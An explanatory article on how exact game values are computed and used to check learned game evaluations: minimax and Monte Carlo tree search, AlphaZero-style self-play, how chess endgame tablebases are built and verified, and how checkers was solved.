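# Checking learned game evaluations against solved games and endgame tablebases

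## Exact game values and learned evaluations

For a few board games, and for the endgames of several others, researchers have computed whether every position is a win, loss or draw under perfect play. These results cover all chess positions with up to seven pieces and all checkers positions with up to ten. Researchers can test a game program by comparing its move or predicted result in one of these positions with the known answer. Many of the programs tested learned to judge positions by playing against themselves, and they play far better than any human. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that neither people nor computers can determine perfect play in an ordinary chess middlegame. The tests therefore have to use endgames and small games.

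### The value of a position

The games in question have two players who move in turn, no dice and no hidden cards, and whatever one player gains the other loses. One can draw such a game as a tree. Each node is a position, each branch is a legal move, and a line of play stops where the rules end the game. Score the final positions from White's side: +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a Black win. The *game-theoretic value* V of every earlier position s then follows from a rule called minimax:

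- if the game is over in s, V(s) is the result;
- if White is to move, V(s) is the largest V among the positions White can move to;
- if Black is to move, V(s) is the smallest V among the positions Black can move to.

In words, V(s) is the result when both sides play perfectly from s onwards.

In a very small example, White has two moves, A and B. Black has two replies to each, which lead to four different positions. In each position, White makes one last move that ends the game.

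| White's first move | Position after Black's reply | Results open to White's last move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | win or draw | +1 |
| A | 2 | draw or loss | 0 |
| B | 3 | loss only | −1 |
| B | 4 | win only | +1 |

The calculation works backward from the end of the game. White chooses the win in position 1 and the draw in position 2. After A, Black can choose between +1 and 0 and picks position 2, so A is worth 0. After B, Black can choose between −1 and +1 and picks position 3, so B is worth −1. White prefers A, and the game is a draw. The value of B doesn't depend on how many of Black's replies lose, because Black needs only one good reply. Half of the replies lose immediately, which might tempt a human player to try B.

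Real game trees are often too large to calculate in full. With b legal moves in each position and a game of d single moves (a single move by one side is a *ply*), a full calculation visits about b^d positions. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, puts the figure for chess at 10^123 or more, assuming 35 legal moves per position and 80 plies. Alpha-beta search reduces the count by skipping branches that cannot affect the answer. In the example, once a program has found that A is worth 0 and that position 3 gives Black a win, it can skip position 4 because B must be worse than A. In the best case, the search visits about b^(d/2) positions, which is still far too many for a whole game of chess. For endgames with few pieces, researchers instead work backwards from the finished positions, a method called retrograde analysis.

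### Weak and strong solutions

Someone who wants only the value of the start can skip position 4. They don't need the exact value of position 1 either. To show that A secures a draw, they only need to establish that White gets at least a draw in position 1. Whether White can win there doesn't matter, because a Black player who knows the game will avoid that position.

"Solved" has more than one meaning. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) is the source of the usual terms. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when researchers know the value of the starting position, even if they don't know how to achieve it. The standard example is Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex allows no draws and an extra move can never hurt, so the first player must have a win, but this argument doesn't show which moves win. A game is *weakly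 solved* when researchers also have a strategy that secures the value from the start, and *strongly solved* when they have such a strategy for every legal position. Allis adds that the strategy must run on reasonable resources, such as a state-of-the-art computer and a few minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, because searching the whole tree would work given unlimited time.

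Allis illustrates the difference between weakly and strongly solving a game with tic-tac-toe, which is a draw with best play. A player who has weakly solved it only has to draw every game, so if her opponent blunders, she may miss the win and still be following her solution. In the example above, the same player would open with A and take the draw even after Black blunders into position 1.

The difference between weak and strong solutions matters for an audit because only a strong solution lets a researcher look up the value of any position. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) weakly solved checkers, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. They warn that their proof may not show how to win after one side has made a losing mistake, and an auditor would want to check such positions. However, the same project strongly solved all positions with ten pieces or fewer.

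Some whole games have been strongly solved, though mostly smaller ones. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, lists awari, an African game of sowing stones, with exact values for all 889,063,398,406 reachable positions. According to *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), Othello was weakly solved in 2023, while chess and Go are still unsolved. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a level between weak and strong, in which the solution covers every position that can be reached when one side must play optimal moves.

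A strong solution makes it easy to check a move. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes how a program plays from a full database by looking up the value of each position it could move to and picking the best. An auditor can make the same lookups to check whether the tested program's move is among the best. A program that uses only these values can move from one winning position to another forever without winning, so databases often store the distance to the win as well.

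### Evaluation, policy and search

Where there is no table, a program has to estimate a position's value. A game-playing program, which chess players call an *engine*, has two parts. The *evaluation* gives a position a number without looking ahead. The *search* looks ahead and combines the evaluations of the positions it reaches.

Stockfish, a free chess engine that for years usually won the major engine tournaments, long used a hand-designed evaluation, a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Alpha-beta search then applied the minimax rule to these numbers as if they were true values. In version 12, released in 2020, the developers introduced NNUE, a small neural network for evaluation that is fast enough to run on ordinary processors. Minimax yields an exact value only when the lines that matter end in finished games or tablebase positions. Otherwise,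 the accuracy of its result depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program built at DeepMind. AlphaZero uses one neural network, which takes in a position s and returns (p, v) = f(s). The *policy*, p, gives a probability for each legal move. The *value estimate*, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move. A value estimate can be a fraction such as 0.3, although an exact value in chess can only be −1, 0 or +1. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, replaces the single number with separate scores for win, draw and loss, as described in its *Alphazero Primer*.

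In *raw policy* play, such a network plays without search, taking the move with the highest probability. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tests a network with and without search during training, because raw policy play measures the immediate choice of move, while play with search measures how useful the policy and the value estimate are together. The two results can differ, so an audit that reports only one is incomplete.

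### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero's search starts with a tree that contains only the current position and grows it one simulation at a time. Each simulation has four steps.

1. *Select.* From the current position the search moves down the tree, and in each position it takes the move with the largest sum Q + U. Q is the average of the value estimates that earlier simulations found after that move. U is an exploration term, proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of simulations that have already gone through it.
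2. *Expand.* On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it.
3. *Evaluate.* The network computes a policy and a value estimate for the new position. Older programs of this family played random moves to the end of the game at this point and used the result.
4. *Back up.* The new value estimate travels back along the path. Every move on it gets one more visit and a new average, with the sign reversed at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

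The average value and the exploration term U can favor different moves, as an invented example shows. Move C has probability 0.7, nine visits and an average of 0.10. Move D has probability 0.3, one visit and an average of 0.05. If we leave out a factor that is the same for both moves, U is 0.07 for C and 0.15 for D. The sums are 0.17 and 0.20, so the next simulation goes to D, although C has both the higher probability and the higher average. If that simulation reaches a new position worth 0.45 to the player choosing the move, D's average rises to 0.25 and its U falls to 0.10. Their sum is 0.35, so D gets the following simulation too. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

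Unlike minimax, this procedure takes averages. In the example with positions 1 to 4, if a search visits positions 3 and 4 equally often, B averages 0 and looks like a draw, though its value is −1. The selection step corrects this over time. Position 3 has the better average for Black, so when it is Black's turn the search visits it more and more often, and B's average moves towards −1. Haque notes that an older version of the method, without a policy, converges on the best move given unlimited simulations but may miss it when there are few. The speed of the correction depends a good deal on the network, because a move with a tiny policy probability has a tiny exploration term, and a search of a few hundred simulations may hardly visit it.

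Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging a neural network's evaluations over a large part of the tree tends to cancel its stray errors, while alpha-beta search carries the largest error up to the root. They offer this as a reason their method may work well in chess, but their matches do not test it separately. Errors also cancel only when some evaluations are too high and others too low. If the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, averaging more of them does not help.

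### The self-play loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play. The program plays both sides, running a search of 800 simulations for each move. During training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits in the search, so that the games vary. The rules determine the result of each finished game. Training then moves the network's value estimate for each position towards that result, and its policy towards the share of visits the search gave each move. The updated network plays the next games. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialised processors.

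AlphaZero's training can improve its policy because a search usually finds better moves than the raw policy that guides it. The policy learns to imitate those moves, and a better policy then improves the search. The only outside information is the rules of the game and the result of each game under those rules, apart from some small additions that Silver and colleagues list. The network's inputs and outputs follow the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random noise in the search, and very long games of chess count as draws. They gave AlphaZero no human games, opening book or endgame tables, so when it handles an endgame correctly, the knowledge came from training or from the search during play.

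Most audits of this kind of learning use open-source programs. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is a version of AlphaZero for chess, rebuilt by volunteers who donate computing time. Haque reports that it had passed AlphaZero's published strength by 2020, and the Stockfish team reported that it faced Stockfish in most of the finals of the big engine tournaments of 2023. Haque and colleagues call KataGo the strongest open AlphaZero-type program for Go. Its network also predicts the score and which player will own each part of the board.

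### Winning matches and being right

People usually measure such programs by matches. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 at one minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none, which is good evidence that it was the stronger player under those conditions. Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, are calculated from results like these, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. The scale has no fixed value for perfect play. When the Stockfish team announced that version 19 had gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, users could tell which version to install, but not how many winning positions the new version still fails to win.

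Match results can prove that a program makes mistakes. Haque and colleagues observe that when a strong program plays itself, both White and Black win some of the games. Perfect players starting from the same position would get the same result every time, so some of those games must contain mistakes, though we cannot tell from the results which moves were wrong. An unbroken run of draws would be weak evidence of perfect play, since two copies of one program can overlook the same win.

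If the table gives a position as a win and the program's move leads to a draw, the move was wrong, however many matches the program has won. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) checks a hand-built network against the exact solution, position by position, for two chess endgames. It uses statistical evidence for two games that nobody has solved on their standard boards in any of the three senses.

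## How chess endgame tablebases are computed and checked

An *endgame tablebase* is a table that holds the exact value of every chess position with a given small set of pieces. Cox (2008) explains in *Play Chess with God* that such tables are feasible because, with few pieces on the board, even a very large number of move sequences keep passing through the same, relatively few positions. For example, White's king and rook against Black's king have only about 400,000 legal positions. This endgame is written KRk, with White's pieces in capitals and Black's in small letters (K king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, N knight, P pawn).

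### Working backwards from mate

Richard Bellman proposed retrograde analysis, the method of working backwards from finished positions, in 1965. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (2023) gives the rule in a compact form. Let White be the side trying to win. Mate(0) is the set of positions in which Black is in checkmate, meaning that Black's king is under attack and no legal move saves it. Mate(n) is the set in which White can force checkmate in n plies but no fewer. Once the sets up to Mate(n) are complete, a position outside them belongs to Mate(n+1) if

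- it is White's turn and at least one move leads into Mate(n), or
- it is Black's turn, Black has a legal move, and every legal move leads into one of the sets from Mate(0) to Mate(n).

This is the same minimax rule, applied backward from the end of the game. Taking moves back from the positions marked in the previous round is quicker than testing every position in every round, because only positions one move before those can be newly marked.

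1. List every legal placement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. A placement is illegal if the side that has just moved left its own king under attack.
2. Mark every checkmate with 0.
3. From each newly marked position, take back one move in every possible way. Programmers call these backward moves *unmoves*.
4. If the earlier position has no mark yet and it is White's turn, mark it. If it is Black's turn, go through all of Black's legal moves and mark the position only if every one of them leads to a marked position.
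5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no further position can get a mark. Then do the same for Black's wins. Whatever is still unmarked is a draw.

Here are four positions from KRk. Letters a to h name the columns of the board and numbers 1 to 8 the rows.

| Plies to mate | White king | White rook | Black king | To move | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b6 | c8 | a8 | Black | checkmate |
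| 1 | b6 | c1 | a8 | White | the rook mates on c8 |
| 2 | b6 | c1 | b8 | Black | the only legal move is to a8 |
| 3 | b6 | c2 | b8 | White | the rook moves to c1 |

In the checkmate, White's last move must have been a rook move up the c-column. If the rook had come along the top row, or if the king had made the last move, Black would have been in check with White to move, which is illegal. So the checkmate has seven predecessors, with the rook on any square from c1 to c7, and all of them get a 1.

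With the rook on c1, the next step is to undo a move by Black. The black king can only have come from b8, since a7 and b7 are next to White's king. From b8 its only legal move is back to a8, so the position gets a 2. With the rook on h1 instead, undoing the same move produces a candidate that fails the test, because Black can also go to c8. White has no immediate mate there, since the king can answer a check on h8 by moving to d7. That position is left for a later round.

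Undoing a White move from the position in the third row of the table gives several possible earlier positions, including the one with the rook on c2. The rook could also have come from h1, but that position, with White to move, is already marked 1 because White can mate immediately by moving the rook to h8.

Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* gives the finished counts for KRk. With White to move, all 175,168 legal positions are wins, and White needs at most 16 moves. (Chess players count a move by each side as one move, so the last row above is a mate in two.) With Black to move, 201,700 of 223,944 positions are wins for White. The other 22,244 must be positions where Black can take the rook immediately or is in *stalemate*, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Any other move by Black leaves White to move with the rook still on the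 board, and White wins all such positions.

The procedure never searches for draws. In a drawn game, both sides may be able to move their pieces back and forth forever, so there is often no final position to work back from.

### Why the smaller tables come first

A capture moves the game to another table. If White has king, queen and rook and Black's king takes the queen, the game continues in KRk, and the program has to look up the answer there. Promotion also leads to another table. The number of pieces stays the same, but a pawn that reaches the last row becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight.

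Lichess' *Op1* (2026) describes the order in which eight-piece endgames must be computed. Endgames without pawns need only the seven-piece tables, which cover the positions after a capture. Endgames with one pawn also need the pawnless eight-piece tables, because the pawn can promote. Those with two pawns also need the one-pawn tables, and so on up to six pawns. A correct table for KRPPPkrp requires 175 other eight-piece endgames. If pawns could promote only to queens, eight would be enough, but some positions would have the wrong value, because occasionally only promotion to a rook, bishop or knight wins or saves the game.

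Captures also make it harder to know when to stop calculating. In KQRk, White to move always mates within six moves, but Black to move can sometimes take the queen and hold out for 16 moves against the rook. Hurd therefore had to continue the calculation to 16 moves to prove the result, even though it seemed to have settled after six.

Computing a table without the smaller tables it depends on risks errors. In *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, Hurd and Haworth describe a six-piece table from 1987 for which Van den Herik's team replaced missing smaller tables with handwritten chess rules. The team warned readers about the substitution, and another researcher found faults in both the rules and the results.

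### What the tables store

The smallest useful entry is the result: win, draw or loss. Most tables also store a distance to the win. Lichess describes three measures, each of which counts the moves the winning side needs when both sides play their best by that measure:

- *depth to mate* (DTM) counts the moves to checkmate;
- *depth to conversion* (DTC) counts the moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win;
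- *depth to zeroing* (DTZ) counts the moves to checkmate or to a capture or any pawn move that keeps the win.

Depth to mate and depth to conversion can favor different moves. For example, suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c2, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and it is White's move. White can check on c7 and mate on the next move, so the depth to mate is 2. White can instead take the rook, which makes the depth to conversion 1 but delays mate until the third move. Both moves win, so an auditor who checks only the result would accept either.

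The differences matter more under the *50-move rule*, which lets a player claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose White can choose between a mate in 60 with no captures or pawn moves on the way, and a slower plan that advances a pawn on move 40 and mates on move 75. The first plan has the shorter depth to mate, but Black can claim a draw after fifty moves. A player following depth to zeroing would choose the second. Lichess writes that, of the three measures, only depth to zeroing calculated with the rule in force reliably avoids the 50-move draw where avoiding it is possible. Some of the resulting play looks odd, because the winner pushes pawns as early as the win allows.

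The 50-move rule turns some wins into draws because even the fastest plan takes too long to reach a capture or pawn move. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, gives the example of a seven-piece position in which Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture. The *Syzygy* tables, which store results and DTZ, therefore separate ordinary wins and losses from those the rule turns into draws. An auditor has to choose one version of the rules, or risk calling a draw a mistake when it was the best result available.

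An engine must also interpret a table's distances by the metric the table uses. Hurd and Haworth give a position where White's queen can take a rook, but an engine that reads DTZ as depth to mate keeps giving check instead. Before the capture, the table shows a small number, the distance to the capture. Afterwards it shows a larger one, the distance to the next goal. The engine treats this increase as a move away from mate, so it avoids the capture.

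### From four pieces to seven, and part of eight

Hurd traces the first published construction of endgame tablebases to Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 doctoral thesis. Cox writes that the computer scientist Ken Thompson worked on four-piece endgames in the late 1970s and published papers on five-piece endgames in 1986 and six-piece endgames in 1996. Memory was the main obstacle. According to *A Memory Efficient Retrograde Algorithm and Its Application To Chinese Chess Endgames*, Thompson's 1986 method needed either two bits of memory per position or random access to files on disk, and it produced the result for only one side.

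Eugene Nalimov's tables, which store depth to mate, covered six pieces by 2005. The Gaviota tables of 2008 store the same measure for up to five pieces. The sizes below are listed separately for each number of pieces, including kings, and count mirror images of a position once.

| Pieces | Legal positions | Tables with depth to mate | Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 51.5 KB (Gaviota, 2008) | 25.8 KB (2013) |
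| 4 | 125,246,598 | 27.3 MB (Gaviota, 2008) | 4.3 MB (2013) |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 7.0 GB (Gaviota, 2008) | 980 MB (2013) |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 1.2 TB (Nalimov, 2005) | 160 GB (2013) |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 100 TB or more (Lomonosov, 2012) | 18.4 TB (2018) |

The Lomonosov tables, named after the Moscow supercomputer that produced them, left out endgames with six pieces against a bare king. The 2018 Syzygy set includes them, and revoof calls it the first truly complete seven-piece tablebase. Ronald de Man wrote the generator, and Bojun Guo ran it for five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The compressed set takes about 0.35 bits per position.

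Tablebases do little to improve a strong engine's match results. *Tablebase suggestion* (Ajedrecista, Jouni and colleagues, 2026), a discussion on the TalkChess forum, includes a test of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tables and Stockfish without them. The version without tables scored 49.82%, a difference within the margin of error. This doesn't show that Stockfish plays endgames perfectly, since the tables may have been able to change the result in only a few games.

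Eight pieces allow about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions, about ninety times as many as seven. As of 2026, tables are available for only some of them. Marc Bourzutschky computed these tables, and he and Niklas Fiekas put them online at Lichess, which announced them in February. They cover *op1*, the set of positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither pawn of such a pair can promote until there is a capture, and a capture leads to the seven-piece tables. All other moves stay inside op1, so Bourzutschky could solve these positions without the rest of the eight-piece tables.

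The op1 tables hold 5.0 × 10^14 positions, which is only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but covers about half of the eight-piece endgames that people and engines reach. They exclude endgames where one side has only a king and a pawn. They show that in one position from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, the only drawing move was bishop to h1, which analysts had needed about thirty years to establish convincingly.

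Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon". ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* gives an expected size of more than 700 TB for the whole set. Single tables have become easier to compute, however. In the TalkChess discussion, de Man describes a new generator that works mostly from disk and needs only 128 GB of memory, even for the largest pawnless eight-piece table. He estimates that generating such a table would require a 20 TB drive, and he doesn't know where the finished tables would be stored.

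### Checking the tables

The tables have 423 trillion entries, too many for a person to read through, so the usual check compares each entry with the entries for positions one move later. If a position is a mate in five with White to move, at least one move must lead to a position where Black can hold out for exactly four more White moves, and no move may lead to a faster mate.

Checking a table's entries against one another works much better when the table stores distances. A king and bishop cannot force mate against a lone king (KBk), but a faulty table could mark most KBk positions as wins and its entries would still agree. White could always move from one supposed win to another, and every Black move would also lead to one, as long as Black could not take the bishop or reach stalemate. Storing depth to mate exposes the fault, because each win must lead to a position with a smaller depth,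 ending in checkmate, and KBk has no checkmates. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) handles this problem for tables that store a move instead of a value, using a procedure that works backwards to establish that the stored moves force a win.

Looking up the next positions in a large table is difficult because they may be anywhere in the file. Hsu and Liu addressed this problem in *Verification of Endgame Databases* (*ICGA Journal*, 2002). They treat the positions as points in a network, joined by moves, and divide them into groups so that moves from any one group lead to relatively few other groups. A computer can then check one group at a time with only a small part of the table in memory. They tested the method on Chinese chess and expected it to work for Western chess too. It makes the check feasible on ordinary machines, but the check still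 tests only whether the table is internally consistent.

A consistent table can still be wrong if the checking program shares a mistake with the program that made the table. If both programs handle pawn captures incorrectly in the same way, the check will pass. Hurd and Haworth report that Nalimov's verification shared 80% of its code with his generator. The verification did catch some faulty tables, and when Hurd and Haworth wrote, nobody had found an error in the tables Nalimov released.

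Comparing tables from independent programs is a better test. For every endgame with up to five pieces, Nalimov's tables and Christoph Wirth's contain exactly the same number of mutual zugzwangs, positions in which either side would do worse if it had to move. But matching zugzwang counts don't show that the distances are correct. Hurd and Haworth also note that Wirth's software assumed the winner always makes the capture that ends a phase of play, so some of his distances were one ply too long. In checkers, a comparison of two independent endgame databases found errors in both.

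The worst case in their survey was a bug in a generator called FEG. In endgames where the longest mate takes one move, FEG failed to record positions where the side to move was already in checkmate. One such endgame is KNNk, two knights against a bare king, for which Hurd counts only 240 checkmates. The bug affected seven four-piece tables. Larger tables take values from smaller ones, so the errors also spread to 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece tables before Bourzutschky noticed.

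In 2005, Hurd used formal logic to prove endgame tables correct. He wrote the laws of chess, without pawns and castling, as about 60 logical definitions. For example, one allows a rook to move between two different squares in the same row or column, and another forbids jumping over pieces. He entered these into HOL4, a program that accepts a statement only if it follows by the rules of logic. Listing millions of positions inside a proof would be impractical, so he stored each set of positions as a *binary decision diagram*, a compressed chart of yes-or-no questions about where the pieces stand. He started from the checkmates and used each proved set to prove the next.

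The run took a little over five hours and covered every pawnless endgame with up to four pieces. Anyone who doubts the result can check the definitions against the rulebook, since they are short, but must also trust the logic program and the software that handles the diagrams. The numbers agree with Nalimov's. Hurd suggests testing other tables against the proved ones by looking up random positions and comparing total counts.

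Nobody has taken proof much further. Hurd's method cannot go beyond four pieces because the diagrams compress large sets of chess positions too poorly. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* instead proves that the generating program is correct, so its tables need no separate proof. Its example is a small Roman board game in which three hunters surround a bear. The author doubts that the approach in its current form could handle chess endgames with more than four pieces.

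Confidence in the tables for five to seven pieces comes from consistency checks, agreement between separate programs, and years of use by people with good reason to report mistakes. This evidence is weaker than proof, but it seems good enough for comparing engines. A researcher who wants a table of known origin can compute one for a small endgame. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* does this for its two chess endgames, so that the tables share no code or data with the network being tested.

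### What the tables leave out

The tables usually assume that neither player can castle, which means moving the king and a rook in a single turn. The Chess Programming Wiki notes that a table could include positions with castling rights, but most don't. This hardly matters in real games. Hurd and Haworth cite the chess writer Tim Krabbé's observation that castling rights had never survived to move 49, though composed puzzles sometimes depend on castling rights.

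A table also doesn't record how the game reached a position. Entries that account for the 50-move rule are normally calculated as if the count had just restarted. If forty moves have already passed without a capture or pawn move, a win that needs fifteen more such moves exceeds the limit.

Chess also lets a player claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. This rule doesn't change the tablebase values, because a winner who shortens the distance with every move never returns to an earlier position. But it can change the result of a test game, since an engine may keep moving between won positions until one occurs for the third time and its opponent can claim a draw.

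In Chinese chess, a position's value can depend on the moves that led to it, because a player who checks forever while the opponent does not loses the game. *The Nature of Retrograde Analysis for Chinese Chess* warns that ordinary retrograde analysis can produce wrong tables because it calls every position it hasn't marked as a win or loss a draw. Endgames where only one side has attacking pieces don't have this problem, and researchers had correctly solved 151 of them.

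## How checkers was solved and which positions the proof settles

In checkers (draughts in Britain), two players move pieces diagonally on 32 of a chessboard's 64 squares. Each side starts with twelve checkers, which move one square forward. A checker that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backward. A player who can capture must do so, so the board empties quickly. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many to tabulate, so the proof that the game is a draw combines a table of endgames with a search from the opening.

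### From player to solver

Some people believed checkers was solved long before it was. In 1963 a learning program by Arthur Samuel won one game against a capable player named Nealy. According to *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Nealy lost that game through a trivial mistake and won a match a year later without losing a game. AI researchers still moved on to chess.

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, came to checkers from chess in 1989. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* quotes him as saying he "naively thought" he could solve the game. He had 16 megabytes of computer memory, and he soon settled for trying to build a program that could beat Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. The program, Chinook, looked ahead with alpha-beta search and scored the positions it reached. When an endgame database covered a position,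 Chinook used the exact value instead.

Tinsley beat Chinook in their 1992 match by four wins to two, with 33 draws (Chang 2007, New York Times). One of his wins was a forfeit after computer trouble. In the 1994 rematch he withdrew because of illness after six draws, and he died some months later. By 1996 Chinook was stronger than any living player, but the unfinished match didn't show which of the two had been better. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) point out in *Checkers Is Solved* that a proof would settle the matter, because a perfect program never loses if checkers is a draw, while even Tinsley occasionally made a losing mistake.

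### The databases and the search that meets them

Chinook's endgame databases became the foundation of the proof. By the mid-1990s they covered all 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces. The rest of the game was still too hard to solve, so the team stopped. When they started again in 2001, faster computers took a month to redo what had first taken seven years. By 2005 the databases held the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, 39 trillion in all.

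The team used retrograde analysis, as chess researchers do, and the rules of checkers helped them divide the work. Because an ordinary checker never moves backward, the team could finish all positions in which a side's most advanced checker stood on the seventh row before starting on those where it stood on the sixth. Captures are forced, so if a position contains one, every legal move leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose value the team already had. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) reports that looking up those values typically settled more than 60% of the positions in a batch on its own.

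To keep the files small, they left out every position in which either side could capture, because a short search recovers its value. For the rest they stored only win, loss or draw, and the full set fits in 237 gigabytes, an average of 154 positions per byte. Because the databases don't store the distance to a win, a program can't use it as a guide, and some wins are very long. Ed Gilbert, an engineer who wrote the checkers program Kingsrow, found a win of 279 plies with five kings against three kings and two checkers.

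The databases cover less than a ten-millionth of all checkers positions, so the search has to connect the opening to them. A program called the *manager* stored the proof tree built so far and chose which positions to examine next. It sent them several hundred at a time to programs called *solvers*, which ran on about 50 computers in the final year.

A solver first ran Chinook for about 15 seconds, looking 17 to 23 plies ahead. This search occasionally proved a win or a loss, but usually it produced only a score. A second program then spent up to 100 seconds searching for a proof. It could return a full result, a bound such as "at least a draw", or nothing.

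The manager and the second program both used proof-number search, a method from Allis's thesis that works first on whatever looks easiest to prove. A position's *proof number* is a lower bound on how many more positions the program must examine to prove a claim about it, such as "Black wins". Suppose a position has two legal moves, leading to positions with proof numbers 2 and 5. If it is Black's turn, one winning move is enough, so the original position gets the smaller number, 2. If it is White's turn, both moves must lose for White, so it gets the sum, 7. The search follows the route down the tree that looks like the least work, examines the position at the end, and updates the numbers on the way back.

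The team also gave the manager one line of best play from the checkers literature, leading from the opening into the databases. The manager didn't need this line to complete the proof, but in the team's experience, without it the program wasted a lot of effort searching for the important lines.

### How scores guided the order of work

Most of the effort went into positions that an expert would consider already decided. When more than ten pieces remain on the board, a player in a hopeless position can delay reaching the databases by making terrible moves, and a proof has to include a reply to all of them. The team therefore postponed work on hopeless positions until they could see which ones mattered.

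*Solving Checkers* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2005) describes the method in its account of the White Doctor, an opening in which Black stands so badly that experts recommend giving up a checker early to relieve the pressure. Chinook values a checker at 100 points, and the manager began with a threshold of 125. It treated scores of 125 or more as likely wins and scores of −125 or less as likely losses, and completed a proof on that assumption. Then it raised the threshold to 130, reopened the positions whose scores no longer qualified, and completed the proof again. It continued in steps of 5 until the threshold exceeded the largest possible score, so that no position could count as a win or a loss on its score alone.

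Suppose Chinook gives a position a score of 180. In the first round, the solver tries to prove the position's value but runs out of time, so the manager lists it as a likely win. That is enough until the threshold reaches 185, when the proof requires a proven result. By then, the search may have found a better earlier move for the losing side, in which case the proof no longer passes through this position and the solver doesn't have to settle it. If the score is 300, more than twice the first threshold, the solver doesn't attempt a proof in the first round.

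A misleading score can therefore waste a lot of computing time, but it cannot change the result, as long as the final round replaces every likely win and loss with a proven value. The team nearly missed a violation of this condition in its proof of the White Doctor opening. They completed the first version, at threshold 125, in a month, then spent eight months raising the threshold and looking for bugs. In August 2004 they thought they had finished, but an inspection showed that the program had dropped some positions in which one side was at least seven checkers ahead. Nobody doubted who was winning those positions, but the proof had relied on that judgment. In January 2005 the team announced a tentative proof that the opening is a draw. The University of Alberta's *Historical News* from that month mentions the problem with lopsided positions and includes a request for players to look for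 further flaws.

### One good reply against every move

To prove that checkers is a draw, the team had to show that both Black, who moves first, and White can force at least a draw. The first three plies of the proof are small enough to set out in full. Checkers players number the squares from 1 to 32, so 09-13 is a move from square 9 to square 13.

| Black's first move | White replies covered | Black's next moves covered | Result for Black |
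|---|---|---|---|
| 09-13 | all seven | one against each reply | draw in all seven lines |
| 09-14 | 23-18 | 14-23 (forced) | at most a draw |
| 10-14 | 23-18 | 14-23 (forced) | at most a draw |
| 10-15 | 22-18 | 15-22 (forced) | at most a draw |
| 11-15 | 22-18 | 15-22 (forced) | at most a draw |
| 11-16 | 23-19 | 16-23 (forced) | at most a draw |
| 12-16 | 24-19 | all seven | one loss, six at most a draw |

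The first row shows that Black can draw. Black chooses the first move, so the proof needs only one that secures a draw, and the team used 09-13. White has seven possible replies, and the proof must cover them all, but it needs only one drawing move for Black against each.

To show that White can draw, the proof has to cover all seven of Black's first moves, but only one good White reply to each. In five cases the team chose a reply that forces Black to capture, which leaves a single continuation to examine. White also has a forcing reply to 12-16, but human analysts thought that it loses, and the early computer analysis supported that view. The team used 24-19 instead and had to cover all seven Black moves that can follow.

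That makes 19 three-ply sequences out of roughly 300. The White Doctor, which begins 10-14 22-18 12-16, is not among them, because the proof needs only one reply to 10-14 and uses 23-18. Further down the tree, the proof likewise needs only one move for the side defending the draw at each of its turns, but it must cover every move the opponent can make until the line reaches the databases or a draw by repetition.

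Schaeffer and colleagues finished the proof in April 2007. The program managing the proof had sent out about 15 million positions to be searched, and the longest line it examined was 154 plies. They put the total at roughly 10^14 positions, based on 10^7 stored positions with a search of about 10^7 positions for each. This is about one five-millionth of all possible checkers positions, and the share examined is smaller because different searches often visit the same position.

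### Which positions an auditor can check

With ten pieces or fewer on the board, an auditor can check every move against the databases. With more pieces, the auditor depends on the proof tree. The tree has exact values for some positions but only bounds for many others, because the team stopped once a bound was good enough for the proof.

Of the 19 openings, seven are proven draws and one is a proven loss for Black. The other eleven have only an upper bound, meaning Black cannot win but might lose. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) reported that all 19 end in draws, which the proof doesn't establish.

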